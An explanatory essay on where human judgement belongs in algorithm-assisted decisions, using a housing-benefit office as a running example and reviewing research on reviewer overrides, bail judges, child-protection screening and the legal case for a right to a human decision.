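# Where to keep human judgement in algorithm-assisted decisions

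## What is a human role in an algorithm-assisted decision?

In an algorithm-assisted decision about a case, software supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, and a person may have some part. The human role is whatever that person is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law-review article on the rules that govern such decisions, gives examples from policing, public benefits, job screening and hospital systems that look for brain haemorrhages or sepsis.

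In an office that handles housing-benefit claims, software might read a claim, estimate a 70% chance that it is invalid and recommend refusal. An employee opens the file, looks at the number and signs. This process has separate parts, although the signature makes it look like one act by one person. The 70% is a prediction, an estimate of how likely something is. Somebody also has to use judgement to work out how much each kind of error matters and whether anything about this claimant is unusual. The decision to pay or refuse uses both prediction and judgement.

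In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) formally distinguish prediction from judgement. A decision maker must choose an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. A prediction s tells her how probable each state is. She then picks the x with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the payoff u(x, θ) over all states, weighted by their probability given s. Textbooks take the payoff function u as given. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that a person has to work it out, which takes time and effort, and they reserve the word judgement for that work. Their example is card fraud. A bank that knew whether a transaction was genuine would know whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure needs to know, besides the probability of fraud, how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

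The same arithmetic applies to the claims office. Let p be the chance that a claim is invalid, A the harm of paying an invalid claim and B the harm of refusing a valid one. Refusing is the better choice when p × A is larger than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is above B / (A + B). An office that regards the two errors as equally bad refuses above 50%. An office that considers refusing a valid claim five times as bad, because it could leave a family without rent money, refuses only above about 83%. At a score of 70%, the first office refuses the claim and the second pays it. More accurate software would not settle which office weighs the errors correctly, although the two would disagree on fewer claims if scores were closer to 0% or 100%.

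Judgement also includes noticing what is special about a case. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models this as the ability to notice hidden attributes, which are facts that change the value of an action but are left out of the prediction. For example, a claimant may have missed a deadline because she was in hospital, which the form doesn't record. Noticing such a fact is useful only if it can change the decision. A lender without credit scores may refuse everyone by default, so only unrecorded good news about an applicant could change the outcome. With good scores, the same lender accepts high scorers, and unrecorded bad news could change that decision. In the model, better prediction therefore makes it less valuable to spot hidden opportunities and more valuable to spot hidden costs.

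Both papers assume that only people can exercise judgement. This assumption is now dated, because a language model that reads the claimant's letter can also find the hospital stay. Weighing the errors is harder to hand over to a machine, but the employee handling the case need not do it. If a manager set the 83% threshold last spring, the employee who signs today does none of that weighing, and her remaining role is to notice anything odd about the file.

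### The roles

The table below orders the roles by how much of each case the person handles.

| Human role | In the claims office | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with advice | An employee reads the whole file, consults the score if she likes, and decides | No claim moves |
| Approve each case | The software drafts every decision and an employee signs or changes it | No claim moves |
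| Handle exceptions | The software settles the clear claims and passes doubtful or large ones to an employee | Flagged claims wait and the rest go out |
| Watch and stop | The software settles every claim while an employee watches and can halt it | Every decision goes out |
| Hear appeals | An employee reopens a claim when the claimant objects | Refusals stand |
| Audit samples | An employee rereads, say, 100 settled claims a month and reports the faults | Decisions stand and faults recur |
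| Set the rules | A manager picks the refusal threshold and the kinds of claim that the software may settle | The software runs on the old settings |

A reviewer is a person who sees the algorithm's recommendation on a case and can accept or change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation.

The roles rank differently by influence, since the manager affects every file without handling any. They also differ in which mistakes they can catch. An employee who handles exceptions never sees the claims that the software got wrong with high confidence. An appeals officer hears about wrongful refusals but almost never about wrongful payments, because few people complain about being paid. An auditor can find both kinds of mistake, but late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a low-stakes case of auditing in which tutors read the logs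 of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers, after the students have already received them.

### In, on and over the loop

Guidelines and company policies mostly describe these roles by a person's position relative to a decision "loop". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives typical definitions. With a human in the loop, the software only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can override it. A human over the loop, or on the loop (the PDPC uses the two as synonyms), supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also uses "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", and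 adds "human-in-command".

These phrases are too coarse to distinguish the roles in the claims office. The employee who reads the whole file and the employee who signs a draft are both "in" the loop. The watcher and the auditor are both "on" the loop, though only the watcher can stop a wrongful refusal before the letter is sent. No phrase covers the appeals officer. The PDPC's examples of "over" also describe different roles. In one, a driver picks among the routes that a navigation system offers, which looks much like deciding with advice. In another, Suade Labs, which makes software for financial regulation, tunes its model towards false positives or false negatives according to its users' preferences. This is setting the rules, because it involves judging once, for many cases, how much each kind of error matters.

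The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to provide feedback and labels for a model to learn from. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that set-ups with this name fail in different ways, often for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person the scapegoat.

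Scholars can also classify the same employee differently. Suppose a refusal goes out after 24 hours unless she vetoes it. Crootof and colleagues would put her in the loop, because they count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would put her on the loop. They propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether there would be a decision without her. If there would be none, she is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes through by default and she can only stop or change it, she is a switch and is on the loop. A widely used scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens places a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6. Although these levels are adjacent, an employee who says nothing blocks the decision at level 5 and lets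 it through at level 6.

The causal test is the most useful of these tools, and the last column of the table applies it. Baum and Laux also divide "on the loop" into live watching, periodic review and setting limits in advance, which again separates the watcher, the auditor and the manager. But the test does not show whether anyone is thinking. Baum and Laux point out that, by their definition, an employee who must click "approve" on every claim is in the loop even if they read none of them. Crootof and colleagues also deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition, because lawmakers so often put people into decisions without making sure they can do anything useful there.

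A person's position in the process does not show whether the judgement is their own. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have formed the same view by other means. They describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and has gradually come to assess danger by the same approach as its predictive models. She does this even when she overrides an alert, so she provides a weaker independent check on the system than her position suggests.

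Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the loop. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is to move the car up and down, no human is in the loop, since the lift operators are gone, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. Similarly, a loop drawn around one benefit claim leaves out the people who chose the training data, the manager who set the threshold, and whoever decided how many files an employee must clear in a day.

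### Relying too much and too little

Reviewers can rely on software too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the software misreads the date on a tenancy agreement and recommends refusal, and the employee signs the refusal. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, as when the software correctly finds the same rent receipt in two claims, but the employee blames a scanning fault and pays both.

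Those errors on particular cases may be caused by two general tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, an employee might discount a landlord's letter that she would have believed if the software had not recommended refusal. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from software that one would take from a person. For example, someone might see the software make one silly mistake and ignore its next fifty recommendations, while still consulting a colleague who makes such mistakes every month.

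Reviewers' errors don't always reflect a tendency to rely too much on the software. A careful reviewer may still accept a wrong recommendation, while one who signs every file unread makes no over-reliance error when the software is right. The share of recommendations that reviewers override is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 2% could result from excellent software or from reviewers not reading the files.

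### The claim to be tested

A common worry is that competition makes organisations spend so little time on each case that reviewers stop judging and merely approve. On this view, more time would restore their judgement or leave room for other safeguards. These claims are all empirical, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

The first link concerns competitive pressure, the loss that a decision maker expects from being slower or costlier than rivals. This differs from time pressure, which means having less time for a case than careful independent judgement requires. An employee who must clear 120 claims in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a proper reading takes fifteen, she is under time pressure, whatever the cause. A benefits office has no rivals, but a backlog or a tight budget can leave its staff with the same four minutes. High volume can also lead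 an organisation to stop reviewing individual decisions altogether. The ride-hailing company Grab, one of the PDPC's examples, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. At ten seconds each, checking them would occupy over 800 people at once. Partly for this reason, and partly because a poor match seldom endangers anyone, Grab took people out of the individual allocations but kept the model under review. Evidence for the first link therefore has to show that competition reduced the time available for judgement, and that the organisation would otherwise have kept that time.

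A model by Agrawal and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect that hurried reviewers will simply approve what the algorithm recommends. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. In the model, the more kinds of decision a person monitors, the worse she becomes at noticing hidden costs in any one, so she does best to ignore those where her judgement is worth least. The machine then holds real authority over those decisions, even though she would have decided better had she looked. The model assumes this limit on attention, so it is not evidence that the limit exists. It also describes someone who directs her attention where it matters most, whereas a reviewer with four minutes a file may skim the hard claims as quickly as the easy ones. Evidence for the link would have to show that rushed reviewers accept more wrong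 recommendations, not just more recommendations, since the extra ones they accept might be right.

Restoring reviewers' time would not necessarily undo the damage. A reviewer has to spend that time on the file, and she needs the information and the authority to act on what she finds. Reviewers who got into the habit of just signing when they were rushed could keep doing so once they have more time.

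Instead of having a person review every claim, an office could let the software settle most of them and spend the saved hours on trials before launch and audits afterwards. This would follow the European Commission's 2019 position that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it requires. The office would need to measure whether this approach leaves fewer wrong decisions than having a reviewer spend fifteen minutes on every claim. Even then, accuracy alone may not settle the choice, because some laws require human oversight and because a person can serve other purposes, such as treating the claimant with dignity or answering for the result.

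## When does a person make an algorithm's recommendations more accurate?

A reviewer affects accuracy only through her overrides, because a recommendation that she accepts goes out just as it would have without her. In a yes/no decision, such as paying or refusing a claim, overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right result and overriding a right one gives the wrong result. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, g the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides a wrong recommendation, and b the share in which she overrides a right one. Then:

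team accuracy = a + g − b

A person makes an algorithm's recommendations more accurate if she corrects wrong recommendations more often than she overrides right ones. When there are only two options, this means more than half of her overrides must be of wrong recommendations. With three or more options, more than half may not be enough, because she can replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose the software in the claims office makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. A reviewer reads every file and overrides 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 60 of the 900 right ones. The office then gets 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 claims right, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.0%. The reviewer is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation (40%) as a right one (under 7%), but accuracy still falls because there are nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

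She breaks even when that ratio equals a / (1 − a), where a is the software's accuracy. The break-even ratio is 99 for software that is 99% accurate, 9 at 90%, and only 4 at 80%, where the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 82.7%. She could therefore raise accuracy with one version of the software and lower it after an upgrade, without getting any worse at her job.

The office can make her more likely to improve accuracy by choosing which claims she reviews. Suppose she reviews only the claims where the algorithm's confidence is lowest, and she corrects 30 wrong recommendations but overrides 12 right ones. Accuracy rises to 91.8%, because she corrects ten fewer errors than before but introduces 48 fewer. If she reviewed 100 claims and half the recommendations were wrong, she would be only two and a half times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. That would still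 improve accuracy, because any ratio above 1 does when half the recommendations are wrong.

If the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, how often overrides must be right to reduce total harm depends on their direction. A is again the harm of paying an invalid claim, and B is the harm of refusing a valid one. Changing a refusal to a payment prevents B if the claim is valid and causes A if it is not, so these overrides reduce total harm when the share made on valid claims is above A / (A + B). Overrides that change payments to refusals reduce total harm when the share made on invalid claims is above B / (A + B), the office's usual threshold for refusing.

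An office that considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment should therefore want refusals overturned if the reviewer is right more than one time in six, and payments overturned only if the reviewer is right more than five times in six. The reviewer who lowered accuracy to 88.0% would help this office if all her overrides turned refusals into payments, since correcting 40 wrongful refusals would outweigh making 60 wrongful payments.

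### Beating the better of the two

Beating the algorithm is not always enough, because an office whose staff did better without the software could switch it off. A stricter standard is complementarity, where a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. They compared different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

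The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

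One experiment used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Adding a person to the AI therefore lowered accuracy by four percentage points on hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on birds.

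Most of those experiments used older software that sorts cases into categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the averages may not describe work with current systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely separate set of generative AI experiments. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also included a score for the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

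AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also left out preprints, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's.

In other experiments, people failed to tell good recommendations from bad. Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict outcomes for defendants and loan applicants using a risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, these participants predicted better than people without a score but significantly worse than the algorithm. They could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

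Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 online participants a prediction task and let them choose an algorithm or an equally accurate person as their adviser. Some participants had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its output. But they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, so letting them adjust recommendations lowered accuracy.

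The extra uptake could not make up for this loss, because the rival adviser was just as accurate as the algorithm. Letting staff adjust the recommendations might still help in an office where they would otherwise ignore good software and guess. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to vary with the software's reliability, the person's expertise and her access to the information behind the recommendation.

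### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

Experimenters know the right answer to every case they set, but courts and benefit offices often don't know it for the cases they decide. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him. Its records can therefore show whether a judge was right to release someone the algorithm recommended detaining, but not whether a judge was right to detain someone it recommended releasing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

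*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a model that estimated the risk that a defendant in New York City would fail to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. When stricter judges jailed more defendants, they did not start with the riskiest. If they had, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing 48.2% as many people. These figures suggest that judges predict worse than the model, but they don't measure how judges would use its advice.

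In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who had an algorithm's advice in 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. A strict judge sees less misconduct because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. Any remaining difference in misconduct reflects how well each ranks defendants by risk.

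That comparison needs outcomes for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The court's shift system assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. If a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the misconduct rate among those released would therefore show the rate for all defendants below that score. Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The answer depends on this extrapolation. Under the best or worst assumptions about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

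With the extrapolation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and released similar shares of defendants, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

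A court could not reserve overrides for that 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Comparing at a fixed release rate also does not show whether the algorithm recommends detention too readily. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary data from a randomised trial of another pretrial score, which suggest that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. The harm done by detention might then justify some overrides, even if the judge predicts no better than the score.

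Public scrutiny does not seem to make overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before competitive re-elections, but misconduct rates hardly changed. Managers who overrule hiring tests and radiologists who work with AI also often fail to improve accuracy, as later sections describe.

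### Child protection

The most encouraging field evidence comes from social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk that the child would be placed outside the home was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory", and staff could decline it only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done when the score they saw was wrong.

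Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked because the score was miscalculated. They did better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the children whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. So the hotline staff were not just ignoring the score at random.

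These workers could catch the errors partly because they could listen to the caller and look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They also had time to look, and had learned the job before the score existed. Errors in the inputs are unusually easy to find this way. When the inputs are right but the prediction is wrong, the file may contain no sign of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured wrong scores against the scores the model should have displayed, which were themselves only predictions about a child.

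*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to visit. For a random set of families, they could also see a score that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Children whose scores the teams could see later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Using hospital records let the researchers detect harm to children whom nobody had investigated, which the agency's own files might have missed.

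The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, but they found more of the children who were in danger, so they were not simply following the score. When a score was available, they mentioned siblings, custody and recent family changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some work piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. A high score also doesn't mean a visit will help, since an investigator may have been there last month.

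This is strong evidence that the score helped people, but weaker evidence that they improved on it. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how that would have gone. They assumed that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They also assumed that skipping the other children whom workers had investigated would have done no harm. For high-scoring children whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of benefits from a visit. Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did better than the estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

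Those assumptions favor the algorithm, so a real one might have done worse. But the simulated algorithm used a score designed to predict foster care, and software designed to predict where a visit would prevent injury might have done better. Grimon and Mills's claim that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it.

### Why some overrides help

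The child-protection workers had information that the software lacked, above all what the caller had just said. The better bail judges also seem to have used extra information well. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group of judges using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race.

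Extra information alone is therefore not enough. All the judges received the same kind of report before each hearing, and most made worse decisions with the information it added. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* describes its evidence on what the better judges did differently as suggestive, because it covers 62 judges.

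It also helps if the person and the software make different mistakes. Suppose the software gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and a reviewer working alone gets 800 right. If their errors are unrelated, she is right on 80 of the 100 claims the software gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach 98% accuracy. If she instead gets 90 of those 100 claims wrong, the limit is 91%. But even with unrelated errors, she is wrong on 180 of the 900 claims the software gets right, so overriding it at every disagreement would lower accuracy to her own 80%. She needs some way to tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right.

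A judge could learn when her overrides improve accuracy if she found out how past ones had turned out, but judges seldom do. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who were immediately told whether they were right stopped overestimating violent crime, while those without feedback kept guessing too high. The experiment tested people's own predictions, not their overrides of an algorithm, so it is only indirect evidence that feedback would help reviewers. Feedback is also lopsided when only one of the possible decisions has a visible outcome. For example, a judge may learn from the newspaper that she wrongly released someone, but not that she wrongly detained someone.

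### Sending each case to the person or the machine

An organisation can have software learn which cases to give a reviewer, rather than rely on her to know when she is right. This approach is called learning to defer. A second model learns from past cases that include the algorithm's recommendation, a person's independent decision and the true outcome. It estimates how likely the algorithm and the person each are to be right on a given kind of case. The software then sends each new case to whichever is more likely to be right, allowing for the cost of the person's time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work on this approach, and a method for dividing medical diagnoses between people and machines that was more accurate than either alone.

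For example, suppose the claims office has 800 routine claims and 200 unusual ones. The algorithm gets 95% of the routine claims and 70% of the unusual ones right, while a reviewer gets 90% and 80% right. The algorithm alone is right on 900 claims and the reviewer alone on 880. If the algorithm decides the routine claims and the reviewer decides the unusual ones, they get 920 right.

Sending her the claims where the algorithm's confidence is lowest would give the same result here, but only because she is better at those. If she got 60% of the unusual claims right, sending them to her would lower the total to 880. A good routing system therefore has to account for the reviewer's accuracy as well as the algorithm's.

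Learning about the reviewer is difficult. If the office never finds out whether its refusals were right, the system can't learn from those outcomes. One reviewer may also handle too few cases to show where she is strong, which was also a problem with the estimates for individual judges.

There is still little direct evidence for dividing the work. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they warn that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

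### What newer models may have changed

Some recent teams of people and language models do outperform both the people and the model working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided on stock orders with the help of a standard mathematical method, a language model that adjusted the method's advice, or both. People with both scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of two alternatives: people with only the mathematical method, and the language model without people. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants. But the study used only three scenarios, each with a fixed pattern of demand, so the result may not hold for other patterns.

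Among older results, those in which people improved accuracy are the most likely to be out of date, because better software leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Participants in the bird experiment could fix a net 17 answers per hundred because the AI got 27 wrong. If it had got only five wrong, they could have added at most five percentage points, and only without spoiling any of the 95 right answers. Where the AI was already stronger, better software is less likely to have changed the result in the reviewer's favour.

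Fitting a more powerful model to the same data is unlikely to change the bail results, because Angelova and colleagues found that the city's simple points system predicted misconduct almost as well as a much more sophisticated algorithm. Giving software the information that only judges used, such as a pretrial officer's written note about mental illness, would change the results more. A language model could use such notes, as well as transcripts of calls to a child-protection hotline, which the Allegheny County score did not use. That would reduce the advantage of the better judges and the hotline staff, although none of these studies compared people with software given the same material.

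## What else can a person be kept for?

Even if a reviewer lowers accuracy, an office might keep her for some other purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in the loop. They call these "roles", but "purposes" fits better here, because an employee whose only job is signing refusal letters may serve several at once. Some purposes require so little that a person with no influence over the decision can serve them.

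### Nine purposes

A person kept for corrective, resilience or friction purposes must be able to change what happens. To correct the software, she has to notice a bad recommendation and have the power to alter it. The recommendation may be mistaken, biased against some group, or right for most people but wrong for this one. For example, software might estimate a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one should adjust the estimate.

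Michigan's unemployment agency ran its fraud software, MIDAS, without anyone in this position. MIDAS issued fraud accusations, sent questionnaires to mailboxes people often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. The state then agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but a 44% error rate suggests that a reviewer alone was not enough protection.

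A person can be kept for resilience, to take over or stop the system when it breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts a plane into a dive. That person needs to be able to do the job without the software. A person can also be kept for friction, because people are slow. A regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a trader to approve each trade, which would slow the market even if the trader were no good at spotting bad trades.

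Three more purposes concern what the organisation owes the people it decides about. A person kept to justify decisions, such as by telling a prisoner why he was refused parole, must understand how the software reached its recommendation, but she doesn't need the power to change it. Otherwise, if she doesn't understand it, she is making up reasons afterwards. A person kept for dignity has to treat the claimant as someone to talk to, which takes time. A person kept for accountability answers for the result, and Crootof and colleagues think this is fair only if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

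The other three purposes require no authority. A person can serve as an interface, like a tax adviser who types a client's answers into a program and explains the result. A stand-in is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job, like a driver in a self-driving lorry.

Keeping people in work is a respectable aim, but professionals have an interest in presenting it as error correction. If doctors keep their part in diagnosis because they supposedly catch mistakes, but they actually add them, patients' health suffers to protect doctors' jobs. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state openly why a person is being kept in a decision, partly because requiring better software might be a better way to reduce errors. A stated purpose would also help an office notice when an employee hired to catch errors has become a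 stand-in, which can happen without any change to her job description.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers once divided work between people and machines using lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", known as MABA-MABA lists. Crootof and colleagues write that lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they see that software lacks something, such as a feel for context, and add a person who has it without asking how the two will work together.

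The list can be right about people and machines separately and still give the wrong answer, because the software changes the person's job. An official who interviews claimants learns a lot about their circumstances. If she checks drafts all day instead, she no longer meets claimants and loses the context she was kept to supply. She also has to stay alert through hours of mostly correct drafts, which people find hard.

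The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a serious example. The staff took steps that uncovered the reactor core, partly because a faulty instrument showed an open valve as closed and the control room had no instrument to show whether water covered the core. People can improvise when machines fail, as the list suggests, but the staff were improvising from false information.

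American regulators responded by requiring control rooms designed around what operators can take in. Federal railway rules go further and require designers of automatic train controls to build systems that warn the operator in time to act and tell her what the system is doing and why. Crootof and colleagues found almost no such requirements in the law on algorithmic decisions, which mostly just requires a person to be there.

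### Cases that no rule foresaw

People write a rule before they see the cases it will cover, so it will fit some of them badly. Suppose a benefits office refuses claims that arrive more than 30 days late. One claimant is late because the office posted her form to a flat she had fled after her partner attacked her. The refusal is correct under the rule, so an accuracy test that scores decisions against the rule would count any override as a mistake.

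Individual justice requires an official to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related complaint about courts, where predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population while the law has traditionally claimed to evaluate the individual.

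Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people and machines divide so neatly. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), he points out that a machine can take in facts about an individual, and that an official's good judgement often consists of generalisations from experience. But he allows that the kind of evidence can matter, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

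A fine based on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, because the same people would be fined whatever they did. So individual evidence matters more for deciding whether a claimant committed fraud than for predicting whether she will fall behind with her rent. But Huq thinks this doesn't give claimants a general right to have a human decide, because officials mostly use machine learning to make predictions and the interest in deterrence belongs to the state.

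Even if a language model reads the claimant's letter and flags that she had fled, somebody still has to decide whether the purpose of the deadline justifies waiving it in her case. The argument for having a person decide is partly about who is entitled to make exceptions, so it still applies when the software improves.

The main drawback of individual justice is inequality. Binns (2020) notes that individual justice contradicts what machine-learning researchers call individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. An official who makes an exception for one claimant may refuse another with the same story, or never hear it because the second claimant is bad at writing letters. Binns also warns that human judgement may be spread unevenly. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe a world in which most people get automated treatment while a select few get human attention,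 for example when a platform takes down their posts.

Huq's evidence for this cost comes from American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. Crystal Yang, one of the researchers he cites, estimated that being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. It might be good for sentences to vary more with differences between offenders, but not with which judge happens to hear the case. An office that makes exceptions can reduce this problem by recording its reasons and applying them to the next similar claim.

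### A right to a human decision

If these exceptions matter, perhaps everyone should be able to insist on a human decision. Huq argues against such a right, but his opening example seems to support it. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

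Huq replies that every system makes errors, including criminal trials, so one error does not show that Taylor was wronged. In his view, that depends on whether the system that classified her was a bad one. He thinks that a human check on every decision would often add more errors than it corrected, which fits much of the evidence on overrides in the previous section. Checking only the refusals would be cheaper, but it would still take money from testing the software, which could fix the same fault for everybody. He concludes that people like Taylor are owed a "well-calibrated machine decision", from software that avoids flawed training data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

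This is a good argument against having a person approve every decision, but it is weaker against appeals, because an appeal brings in new information. Taylor could have told an official that the record was wrong, whereas a reviewer checking the files would have seen only the record. Huq considers limiting appeals to people who barely crossed the software's threshold, but that would exclude many cases like hers, since a false criminal record can produce a score far past the threshold. Appeals also help with the testing that Huq prefers, because an office has few other ways to find out about wrongful refusals. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) accordingly proposes a right to contest decisions in addition to oversight of the system as a whole.

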